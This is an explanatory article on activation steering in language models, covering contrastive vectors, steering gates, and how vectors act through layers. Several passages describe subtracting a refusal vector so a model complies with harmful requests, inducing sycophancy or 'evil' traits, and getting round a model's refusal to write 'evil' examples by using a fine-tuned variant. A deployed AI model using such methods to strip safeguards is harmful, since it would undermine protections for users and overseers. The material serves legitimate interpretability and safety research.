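# Activation steering with contrastive vectors, and the tests that measure the traits it induces

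## What activation steering and steering gates are

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it is running, without changing its weights (the numbers the model learned in training). It adds a list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state as the model processes text. A suitable vector can make the model give a more flattering answer to the same question or refuse more often. Many vectors do nothing useful, so researchers test the ones they build. A steering gate is a pass/fail version of this test, which a vector passes if adding it increases the intended trait enough while the text stays usable.

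### Inside the model while it runs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers, 32 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 48 in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each layer computes something from the lists it receives and adds the result to them. This running total is called the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it at a given token and layer as the sum of the token's first list of numbers (its embedding) and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the total for the final token into a probability for every possible next token,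 picks one, and repeats the process.

An activation is the list of numbers, usually a few thousand, that the model computes for one token at one layer. We can think of it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and of a steering vector as a direction in that space. Steering works to the extent that a trait such as flattery corresponds to roughly the same direction across many different texts.

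The whole intervention fits on one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α, the steering coefficient, scales v. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. If activations had only three entries, with h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v = (0.4, 0.1, −0.3) and α = 2, then h′ would be (1.0, −0.8, −0.1). The later layers process h′ as they would an unmodified activation.

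To get v for flattery, a researcher runs the model on many flattering answers and many candid ones, averages the activations of each set at one layer, and subtracts the candid average from the flattering one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built such a vector for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and then prompted it with the claim that people should eat only dessert at every meal. With the vector added at layer 13 and α = 2, the model called this a great idea. With α = −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat. Such experiments compare steered outputs with a baseline, which is the same model on the same prompts with no vector added (α = 0).

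### Where the method came from

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that changed a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Researchers had shifted activations in image generators along a direction that corresponds to smiles. Earlier work on language models had found steering vectors by gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search that must be repeated for each vector. Turner and colleagues replaced the search with a subtraction. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the two activations at one layer, scaled it, and added it while the model continued some other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, a vector for weddings put wedding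 words into more than 90% of completions at the best layer, compared with a baseline of about 2%.

Two other groups arrived at activation steering in 2023 by reading models' internal states. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether some property is present, in this case whether an answer is true. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, they found a 40% gap between how accurately a probe identified true answers from LLaMA 7B's activations and how accurately the model itself answered. They then pushed the activations in the "true" direction during generation, changing only a few dozen attention heads (the separate parts of an attention block) and leaving the rest of the residual stream alone. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained further to follow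 instructions, the intervention raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%.

A few months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extended the programme to honesty, power-seeking, emotion and other concepts in *Representation Engineering*. They called its two halves representation reading and representation control, and cautioned that "what is effective for reading representations may not necessarily enable controlling them."

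Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues introduced at the end of that year, became the standard version. They objected that using a single pair of prompts did not work consistently across behaviours and was fragile when the prompt changed. They instead averaged over hundreds of contrastive pairs, which are matched examples that differ only in whether they show the trait, so that incidental differences in wording would cancel out. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Later papers often cite the work as Rimsky et al. 2024, after its conference version.

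The usual ways to change a model's behaviour are prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). A prompt takes up space in the model's input and has no numerical setting for its strength, while fine-tuning changes the weights. Steering leaves the input and weights unchanged, and α sets its strength, but it requires access to the activations, which the companies behind closed models do not give to outsiders. Which method works best depends on the trait. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to the answer showing the behaviour. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the probability rose from 0.57 at baseline to 0.79 with a system prompt (a standing instruction) asking for the behaviour, 0.83 with the vector, and 0.93 with both. For refusal, it was 0.95 with the system prompt alone, 0.86 with the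 vector, and 0.92 with both. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two graphics processors, and building a vector took under five minutes on one.

### Why a vector needs a test

Any two sets of texts have some average difference in activations, even if they differ in nothing of interest, so having a vector is no evidence that it does anything. Checking how well the activations separate the two sets is not enough either. If a probe can reliably distinguish flattering answers from candid ones, that suggests the model represents flattery, but it doesn't show that steering along that direction would produce more of it.

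Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, reports a clear case of the shortcut failing. In the messages, people shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse, after a remark that showed whether they wanted recognition or criticism. In the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a probe at layer 24 distinguished the two intentions with perfect accuracy, even on phrasings absent from its training. But the mean-difference vector from the same layer failed to steer the model, so it did not pass what Kwon calls the "sanity gate", and increasing its strength tended to produce more of the unwanted criticism. Steering at layer 30 with a trained classifier's weights as the direction did work, raising the share of replies that respected a wish for recognition from 0.65 to 0.98. Because Kwon changed the direction and the layer together, the result doesn't show which change made the steering work.

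In other experiments, the mean difference steers better than the probe's direction. Li and colleagues compared directions on LLaMA 7B, each at its own best strength, and scored the answers on truthfulness and informativeness combined. The baseline scored 30.5%, a random direction 31.2%, the direction of a probe trained to tell true answers from false ones 34.8%, and the mean difference 42.3%. Sadeghi and Becker tested this more systematically in three newer models. They compared a continuous range of directions, from a near-optimal detector to the plain mean difference, at equal disturbance to the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

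This is partly because the detector divides the difference between the two averages by how much the activations vary within each set. A small but very consistent difference can therefore dominate the detector, even if it has little to do with what the model writes next. The mean difference does not account for this variation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a second problem that can also make a mean-difference vector fail. The concept is present in the residual stream, but the direction that separates the examples does not align with the final step that turns the stream into token probabilities. Adding such a vector has no effect on the output.

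Separation can still be a clue to how well steering will work. Across 36 datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better where the two sets of activations overlapped less along the mean-difference line. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) looked for a similar link across 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship. A difference in measurement may explain some of the disagreement. The first study compared the gap between the sets with the spread within each set, while the second used the size of the gap. Even the more favourable result is a correlation over dozens of datasets, so it doesn't show that a particular vector will work.

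A steering gate directly tests whether a vector induces a trait. The tester adds the vector at a chosen layer and strength, scores the outputs for the trait, compares the scores with the baseline, and checks that the text still makes sense. The vector passes if it meets thresholds for both the trait and coherence, ideally fixed beforehand. Zou and colleagues call this a "manipulation" experiment, which can show cause and effect, whereas a probe shows only a correlation.

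Such a check would catch problems even with the standard method. In the multiple-choice results that Panickssery and colleagues report for the larger Llama 2, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.60. Subtracting the vector also lowered the score, to 0.56. A reader who had seen only the dessert conversation, which came from the smaller model, would not have expected adding the vector to lower the score.

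### Two things called a gate

The name "steering gate" is not settled, and many researchers run the test without naming it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes building vectors for traits such as sycophancy and injecting them to see whether the behaviour follows, and calls this validation. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) effectively applies a steering gate by using numerical cut-offs on a judge model's scores to sort traits into natural, steerable and intractable.

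The scope of "gate" in this sense varies between papers. Kwon's sanity gate checks whether a candidate vector works. The "coherence gate" in *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) checks only whether the output is still coherent, which it judges by how many of the adjacent word pairs are distinct, and a change in behaviour counts only if the output passes. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term most broadly, putting each steering method through three gates at one fixed strength. The first tests whether the method controls the behaviour, the second whether the model keeps its general abilities, and the third whether the control survives changes to the prompt, such as a role-play preamble or text in an encoded format.

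In most steering papers from 2026, though, "gate" means a run-time gate, which controls when or how strongly a vector is applied during use. Gates are used because a constant push also affects inputs that did not need it. *Dr. No* (2026) steers models that take both images and text towards abstaining on unanswerable questions. It computes a gate value for each input and multiplies the vector by it, so that the model does not start refusing questions it could have answered. *GAPS* (2026) steers individual neurons, each only when its current value fits the unwanted concept better than the wanted one. In *SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the "SteeringGate" is a small trained network that sets the strength separately for every entry in the activation. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a gate with six constants, tuned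 by searching 432 settings.

A steering gate tests a vector before anyone relies on it. A run-time gate operates while the vector is in use and doesn't test it, and the gate itself may not work well. *VERS* (2026) has a run-time gate that switches steering off at certain points while a reasoning model writes. A control that skipped a similar share of points at random had about the same accuracy (87.75% against 86.75% for the gate) and shortened the output more. Sadeghi and Becker set a pass mark for their run-time gate, which steered the model towards "I don't know" only on questions that a probe had flagged. To pass, the gate had to keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on questions where the model was wrong and unsure, and at most half of the needless abstentions on questions it had been getting right. It passed in one model out of three.

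## Building a steering vector from contrasting examples

Most of the work in building a steering vector is preparing the two sets of text, since the subtraction itself is simple. Two methods recur in the literature. CAA uses multiple-choice questions with ready-made answers, while Anthropic's *Persona vectors* uses longer answers that the model itself writes.

### Contrastive activation addition

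Panickssery and colleagues started from questions with two answer options, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. A question for corrigibility asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A consents and option B does not. They then built the vector in four steps:

1. Write out the question twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once ending with the other letter.
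2. Run the model on both versions and record the residual-stream activation at the answer letter, at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the activation for the opposed answer from the activation for the matching one.
4. Average these differences over all the questions.

As a formula:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(qᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(qᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here N is the number of questions, qᵢ is the i-th question, yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are the letters of its matching and opposed answers, and h is the activation at that letter.

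The model generates no text during this process, so the activation at a single answer letter has to capture the whole behaviour. To check that it could, Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after the letter. It typically justified the answer, and after a sycophantic letter it gave reasons for agreeing with the user even where it would normally disagree.

The two versions of a question differ by one token, so subtracting their activations removes almost everything about the question. The difference between the letters remains, because activations for "A" and "B" always form separate clusters, whatever the behaviour. This difference cancels in the average only if the answer matching the behaviour is A about as often as it is B. If the corrigible answer were always A, the vector would partly represent writing "A". In a useful dataset, the activations also separate by behaviour,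 which in these models began about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this separation was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

### The persona-vector recipe

Several later papers reuse the persona-vector recipe. One is by Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, who build ordinary steering vectors first and then convert them into changes to the weights. The construction of the vector goes like this:

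1. Write prompts that induce the trait and prompts that suppress it, usually as opposite system prompts combined with the same list of questions.
2. Have the model answer under both.
3. Have a judge model remove incoherent answers and answers that don't fit their prompt, such as a candid answer written under instructions to flatter.
4. Run the model on each remaining prompt and answer together, and average the activations at the chosen layer over all the tokens of the answer.
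5. Average these results within each set, and subtract the average for the suppressing set from the average for the inducing set.

The formula is:

v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h̄(x) over D⁺ − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h̄(x) over D⁻

D⁺ and D⁻ are the sets of answers that pass the filter, |D⁺| and |D⁻| are their sizes, and h̄(x) is the average activation over the tokens of answer x. Averaging within each answer first gives long and short answers equal weight.

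Building a steering vector takes a modest amount of text. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes building vectors for eight traits associated with crises in conversations between people and chatbots. For each trait, it used 40 questions and sampled three answers per question, each up to 1,000 tokens long. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for the trait and for coherence. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* also lists 40 questions per trait. One of its questions for "evil" asks what to do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside.

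The filter can remove one answer from a pair and keep the other, so this recipe takes the difference between the two sets' averages instead of averaging paired differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out that the two calculations give the same vector when every pair is complete. Pairing therefore matters because it makes the two sets of text alike in other respects, not because of the arithmetic.

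Following the recipe doesn't guarantee a strong vector. Perin and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 8B and reported the highest trait score, out of 100, that they reached while coherence stayed at 70 or above. Sycophancy rose from 3.6 to 63.9 and hallucination from 17.0 to 61.5, but evil rose only from 0 to 14.1.

### What the subtraction cancels

Suppose that activations had only three entries, and that we had one flattering and one candid answer to each of two questions:

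| | Flattering | Candid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Question 2 | (5, 4, 1) | (1, 4, −1) | (4, 0, 2) |
| Average | (4, 2.5, 1.5) | (1, 2.5, −0.5) | (3, 0, 2) |

The second entry is 1 for both answers to question 1 and 4 for both answers to question 2, as it might be if it tracked the topic. It is the same within each pair, so it cancels when we subtract. The first entry is higher in the flattering answers, so it remains, as we want. The third entry also remains, but we can't tell from the arithmetic what it represents.

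Suppose the third entry tracks answer length, and it is 2 because the flattering answers in our data happen to be longer. Adding (3, 0, 2) will then make answers longer as well as more flattering. Length is a confound here, a difference between the two sets other than the trait. More pairs of the same kind would leave the 2 in the average, but a pair whose flattering answer is shorter would reduce it. For example, adding a third pair with difference (3, 0, −4) would make the average (3, 0, 0).

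Answer length could confound a persona vector, because the recipe prompts for the trait. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that prompting a model for a style often changes how much it writes. Answers prompted to be "Engaging" were longer in 74.6% of comparisons and "Outgoing" ones in 71.5%, against 20.9% for "Efficient". "Impartial" answers stayed closer to the baseline, at 42.6%. Longer answers also tended to be judged friendlier and more empathetic. A judge that filters for strong examples of such traits could therefore keep the longer answers and make the confound worse. If the same judge later scored the steered text, it might also overestimate how much friendliness the vector induced.

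Researchers differ in how closely they match their contrasting examples. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each Big Five personality trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. The researchers read the activation at the last token, averaged the differences between paired sentences, and scaled the result to length 1. (The toy vector (3, 0, 2) would become roughly (0.83, 0, 0.55).) To steer towards low conscientiousness, they reversed the sign of the vector for high conscientiousness, which assumes that the model represents the two as opposites.

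The example prompts in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) are matched more loosely. The formality pair contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. These differ in medium, audience and probably length as well as formality. The sentiment pair is matched more closely, contrasting an enthusiastic review of a product the writer loved with a negative review of one the writer disliked.

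Loosely matched examples don't always make a vector noticeably worse. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) built a vector for answering in German by contrasting German questions and answers with English ones, so the language of the question varied along with the language of the answer. He then built a second vector using only English questions, so that only the answer's language differed, and used each vector as the target for a search over input text. Qwen3-1.7B answered 24 of 30 prompts in German with the looser contrast and 25 with the tighter one, while Gemma 2 2B answered 16 in German with both. The confound here was closely related to the trait, so it may have pushed the model the same way. An unrelated confound, such as topic, is more likely to hurt.

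### How many pairs, and which token

A vector built from only a few pairs depends heavily on which pairs are used. In *Understanding Unreliability*, Joschka Braun measured how quickly the vector stabilises as pairs are added, using CAA at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 36 behaviours. He computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, drew 25 random subsets at each smaller size, and compared their vectors with the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For most behaviours, the similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly high because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference.

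A stable vector isn't necessarily a good one, because adding pairs also stabilises the contribution of any confound that appears in every pair. Braun compared seven prompt formats that used different combinations of an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and the answer letter. With an instruction and no answer letter, ten pairs were enough to give a vector with a similarity above 0.95 to the reference for most behaviours. But these vectors steered no better than the rest. Every format shifted the model towards the behaviour on average, and none was clearly best.

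The seven formats also gave quite different directions for the same behaviour, with similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. One reason is that they take the activation from different tokens. At the end of a question the model predicts which letter to write, but after the letter it predicts what follows, probably just a closing bracket. The choice of token can therefore change the vector a good deal even where it changes the average effect very little. A vector that works need not be the model's only direction for the trait, or the most natural one.

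The differences from two pairs may also point in nearly opposite directions, in which case they largely cancel when averaged and leave a short vector that represents neither pair well. How well such opposition, or overlap between the two sets, predicts failure is a separate question.

### When the model won't write the examples

The persona-vector recipe requires a model that will produce the trait on request. When Winston Zeng, Ali Emami and Jinho Choi applied it to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for *What Models Express*, the model refused to write positive examples for "evil" whenever that word appeared in the system prompt. With D⁺ empty, they had no positive mean and could not compute a vector to put through a steering gate.

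That outcome differs from a failed gate, because the test never began. It also doesn't prove that the model lacks such a direction. The same researchers got a vector from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b that does write such answers, and adding that vector to the original model induced the trait.

This problem affects CAA less because the researchers supply the answers. A model that would refuse to write a harmful answer can still process a letter that stands for one, so the researchers get an activation to subtract. It is hard to know in advance whether the activation at a letter the model would never have chosen is very informative about its behavior.

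### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the variation that the mean difference ignores. It finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, called the first principal component. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues ran PCA on the differences between contrasting examples and used the first component as the direction for the concept. This is meant to capture the main pattern the differences share, even if individual pairs are noisy. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researcher must also decide which way is "more" of the trait, for example by comparing it with the mean difference.

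PCA finds the direction in which the activations vary most, which may not be the trait. In the toy example, the two flattering activations are (3, 1, 2) and (5, 4, 1), and the direction between them is (2, 3, −1). The largest entry is the second, which represents the topic. PCA on the flattering examples alone would therefore bring back the topic, which the subtraction had removed.

### Contrastive covariance subspaces

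Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to separate the variation that belongs to the trait from the variation that doesn't. Their method needs examples of several other concepts as well as the target. It then works as follows:

1. Average the activations for each concept, and average those averages to get a grand mean, μ_G. The starting direction for the target concept t is δ = μ_t − μ_G.
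2. For each concept c, compute a scatter matrix S_c, which records how far that concept's activations lie from the grand mean in every direction.
3. Form A = S_t − r·S̄, where S̄ is the average scatter of the other concepts and r is a number that sets how heavily to penalise it.
4. Take the k directions in which A is largest (its top k eigenvectors). In these directions the target's activations spread far from the centre while the other concepts' activations stay close to it.
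5. Project δ onto those k directions and discard the rest. The result is the steering vector.

If the third entry in the toy example tracked length, and the examples of other concepts also varied a lot in length, this procedure would shrink the 2 in (3, 0, 2) and leave the 3 mostly alone. It might not shrink the 2 if only the flattering examples had unusual lengths, because the examples of other concepts would then vary little in that direction.

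Xenos and colleagues tested whether the projection removes a confound by deliberately adding one to the training data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark of open-ended concepts, and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. They built one training set with the natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. The AxBench score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the text expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

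With the skewed data, the score for the unprojected direction δ fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Its cosine similarity to the planted topic direction was 0.849, so it had largely become a vector for the topic. The projected vector had a similarity of 0.071 to the topic and scored 0.543, which was 88% of its score on the balanced data. The researchers also used the true topic labels to delete the topic direction from δ. This raised the score of δ to 0.583, and the projected vector came close to that without using the labels.

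The 46% drop applies to the difference from the grand mean, and not to the ordinary two-set difference of CAA. A 90% skew towards one topic is also more extreme than a careful researcher would allow. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how badly confounds affect typical vectors. A comparison on ordinary AxBench data is more informative about that. Applying the projection to plain CAA vectors raised their scores by 0.28 to 0.36 points across three models, which suggests that these vectors contained a good deal of material that did not help. The results for Gemma 2 9B show how the methods compare more broadly:

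| Method | AxBench (0–2) | Emotions (0–100) | Big Five (0–100) | TruthfulQA (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 23.2 | 60.7 | 79.5 |
| Mean difference (CAA) | 0.48 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 84.8 |
| PCA, contrast with the other set | 0.44 | 78.4 | 75.8 | 79.9 |
| PCA, target examples only | 0.53 | 77.5 | 72.7 | 85.7 |
| Contrastive covariance | 0.84 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 92.2 |
| Written instruction, no vector | 1.03 | 76.7 | 70.4 | 71.9 |

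The covariance method beats the mean difference on all four benchmarks, while neither version of PCA consistently improves on it. On AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt still worked best.

The covariance method has two extra settings, k and r, which the researchers tuned for each concept. This tuning gives it an advantage over CAA, but even with both settings fixed, it beat every other steering method in 10 of 12 model-benchmark combinations. It also needs more data. Five to ten other concepts were enough for most of the gain, but the estimate of each concept's scatter can become unreliable when there are few examples.

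### Optimised inputs

Akar looked for a string of ordinary tokens that would have the same effect as a steering vector without editing the activations. He built the German vector by mean difference at four layers of Gemma 2 2B and added it at the fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. He then used the resulting activations as the target for a search, which repeatedly swapped tokens in a 20-token suffix to the user's message and kept the swaps that brought the activations closer to the target. After 250 steps, 26 of 30 English prompts with such a suffix produced German answers.

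He then reversed the process to recover a vector from the text. For each prompt, he subtracted the activations without the suffix from the activations with it, then averaged the differences over the 30 prompts. Adding the averaged vector with α = 2 produced German answers to 24 of the prompts, compared with 27 for the original vector at the same positions. Steering each prompt with the vector from its own suffix produced German answers for only 19, so averaging helped here, as it does in CAA.

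This is a new way to obtain a contrast. The two sides are the same prompt with and without an optimised suffix, so nobody has to write trait-showing answers for that step. But the search for the suffix targeted a mean-difference vector, so it also targeted any confound in that vector. Akar also tested the averaged vector on the same 30 prompts used to build it, and the thesis does not report how well the vector steers on new prompts.

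## Adding the vector at one layer and what the model does with it

To use a steering vector, a researcher adds it once to the activation at each steered token. The effect on the model is harder to follow, because all the later layers compute from the changed activation.

### One steered run

Given the same text, a steered run matches a baseline run exactly up to the chosen layer. At that layer, the researcher's code adds αv to the residual stream, and the remaining layers work from the sum. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a typical set-up. The researchers scaled a mean-difference vector to length 1 and added α times this vector at every token at layer 40, halfway through the network. They always took the model's most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain a difference between two outputs.

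They also ran the procedure with α = 0, which should reproduce the model's original answers. Those answers came from different software from the steering runs, so the α = 0 run let them measure how much the change of software alone altered the text.

The model generates one token at a time and takes all the text so far as input. Once steering changes a word, even the layers before the steered one receive different input than in the baseline run. Changing only the first word of an answer can therefore lead to a very different answer.

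### Which tokens receive the vector

Many researchers add the vector at every token of both the prompt and the answer. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this to study refusal in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered only from the start of the answer. *Steering Awareness* (2025) added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The vector then affects the answer tokens only through attention blocks, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

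The token position where a vector is added can determine whether it seems to work. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) steered models that were writing multiple-choice questions, trying to move the correct option from A to B. Steering at the second-to-last token worked much better, and more consistently across layers, than steering at the last one. The paper suggests that vectors built at the last token may carry less information, so the difference may come from the vector as well as from where it was added. Steering sometimes also changed the meaning of the question or its options.

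*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that when a prompt asks for a trait, the size of the resulting shift in activations varies substantially from token to token. In each of the three models it covered, some layers added almost nothing to the shift except at the first few tokens of the question. Adding a constant vector at every token therefore only roughly imitates a written instruction, even when the two produce similar answers.

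### How later layers read the change

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so αv stays in the running total to the end unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the total after the last layer as

h + αv + R(α)

Here h is the activation at the steered layer, and R(α) is everything the later layers add. The vector affects the output directly through αv and indirectly through R(α), which the later layers compute from a stream that contains αv.

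An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's activation. The queries and keys determine how much each token draws from each earlier token, and the values determine what it draws. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) notes that adding a vector to the residual stream changes the queries, keys and values all at once, along with the output of the feed-forward blocks. Steering could therefore act indirectly by changing which tokens the heads draw from, what they draw, or what the feed-forward blocks compute.

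Cheng and colleagues tested these routes for refusal in three small models. In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting the refusal vector led the model to comply with 80% of harmful requests, while adding it led the model to refuse all 100 harmless ones. They then repeated the runs with one route blocked at a time. To block changes in attention patterns, they saved the patterns from an unsteered run on the same text and copied them into the steered run. The model still complied with 74% of harmful requests when the vector was subtracted, and with only 3% of harmless ones when it was added. When they froze the values instead, these figures were 6% and 57%, so most of the effect had gone.

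Averaged over the three models, freezing the attention patterns reduced steering performance by 8.8%, freezing the values reduced it by 64%, and removing the vector from the input to the feed-forward blocks reduced it by 45%. For refusal, the vector therefore mainly changes what the attention heads copy and what the feed-forward blocks compute.

Individual heads can also turn the vector into something easier to interpret. Cheng and colleagues passed it through a head's weights and looked up which vocabulary words the result favoured most. A head in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B consistently gave words such as "forbidding" and "prohibition", even for a trained vector whose own top words were fragments like "httphttps". A vector's top words may therefore not show what it will do. Refusal is unusually easy to steer, though, and other traits may depend on other mechanisms.

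How a vector affects the output also depends on the layer where it is added. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a 2025 study of trained vectors that improve reasoning, reports that a vector added just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B shifted the token probabilities directly and through the last feed-forward block, largely bypassing attention.

### From the activation to the next word

The model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into next-token probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Steering changes the logits and therefore the probabilities.

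Suppose a model is about to describe someone's poem and must choose among three words. Without steering, "fine" scores 2, "good" scores 1 and "brilliant" scores −2. Each unit of α adds 1 to the score of "good" and 2 to the score of "brilliant", and leaves "fine" unchanged.

| α | "fine" | "good" | "brilliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 4 | 1% | 27% | 72% |
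| 6 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

The probability of "good" rises and then falls, although its score rises throughout, because the score of "brilliant" rises faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probabilities of most tokens also rise to a peak and then decline as α grows in a simplified model where each token belongs to exactly one concept. In this model, tokens of the target concept peak later than unrelated ones, and the few tokens that the trait examples favour most strongly over the contrasting examples keep rising.

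The researchers then found the same rise and fall in eleven real models, ranging from a small GPT to recent systems. At α = 200, the most probable next tokens for a sycophancy vector included "brilliant", "superior" and "impeccable", and those for a joy vector included "ecstatic" and "laughter". A lying vector promoted words about honesty and dishonesty, such as "thieves" and "truth". A vector built from examples of lying might make a model talk about lying without making it lie, which is one reason to score whole answers.

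When the steering strength α is very large, the prompt stops affecting the output. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it scores the tokens, so once αv is far larger than everything else in the stream, the token probabilities settle at values that depend only on the direction of v. Useful strengths are well below this limit, in a range where the model favours the trait's words but still spreads its probability over many tokens.

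### Why a raw coefficient means little by itself

Panickssery and colleagues used α = 2 for the dessert conversation, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 200 for their word lists, and the researchers who moved the correct option from A to B used up to 400. These values can't be compared directly, because α multiplies a vector whose length depends on how the researcher prepared it. In *Steering Awareness*, the vectors keep their length from the subtraction, so α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the two sets of examples. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the vector has length 1, so α is the length of the push. The toy vector (3, 0, 2) has a length of about 3.6, so α = 2 on the raw vector pushes as far as α of about 7.2 on the scaled one.

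Activations also differ in length. The typical size of the residual stream changes with depth and from one model to another, so a push that overwhelms one layer may hardly register in another. Raj corrects for both differences by calculating a relative strength:

η = |α| m / r

Here m is the vector's length and r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, which he estimates by averaging over unsteered activations. Vectors for different behaviours have different lengths, so he first rescales all the vectors at a layer to their average length, which makes m the same for each. With m = 15, r = 60 and α = 2, the added vector has length 30, half that of a typical activation, so η = 0.5. At a layer where r is 300, the same vector and coefficient would give η = 0.1.

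Two pushes with the same relative strength η can change the activation differently. Suppose η is 0.5, with an activation of length 60 and a push of length 30. If the push is at right angles to the activation, the sum has length 67 and points about 27 degrees away from the original direction. If the push points in the same direction as the activation, the sum has length 90 and the direction doesn't change. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* argues that steering methods differ mainly in how they combine these changes of angle and length. Some newer methods rotate the activation and keep its length fixed, on the assumption that length carries no information about the concept.

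### Concepts as directions

The usual explanation for why adding a vector works is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and the concept's intensity as how far the activation extends along that direction. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes researchers at Anthropic who split the idea into two claims. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors, so the vector for informal feedback is the sum of a feedback vector and an informality vector. "Intensity as scaling" means that a stronger or more certain concept has a longer vector.

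If both claims held, steering would be easy to understand. Subtracting candid examples from flattering ones would leave the flattery direction, and adding α times that direction would add α units of flattery. Adding the vectors for two traits would produce both.

A good deal of evidence supports the view that models represent concepts approximately as directions in activation space. Probes that look for a single direction can detect many concepts, and adding a vector made by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" is enough to change what a model writes. The vector's direction matters as well as its length. Raj tested seven behaviours in four models and found that CAA vectors did substantially better than random vectors of the same length and vectors built from shuffled labels. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the empirical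 support for approximately linear concepts as overwhelming, but adds that a direction recovered from limited data may contain other concepts too.

Geometry partly explains that mixing. The formal version of the hypothesis also assumes that the directions for concepts that vary independently can be at right angles, so that a push along one leaves the others unchanged. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. For example, three directions in a plane can be at most 120 degrees apart, and at that angle a push of length 1 along one of them moves the activation by −0.5 along each of the other two.

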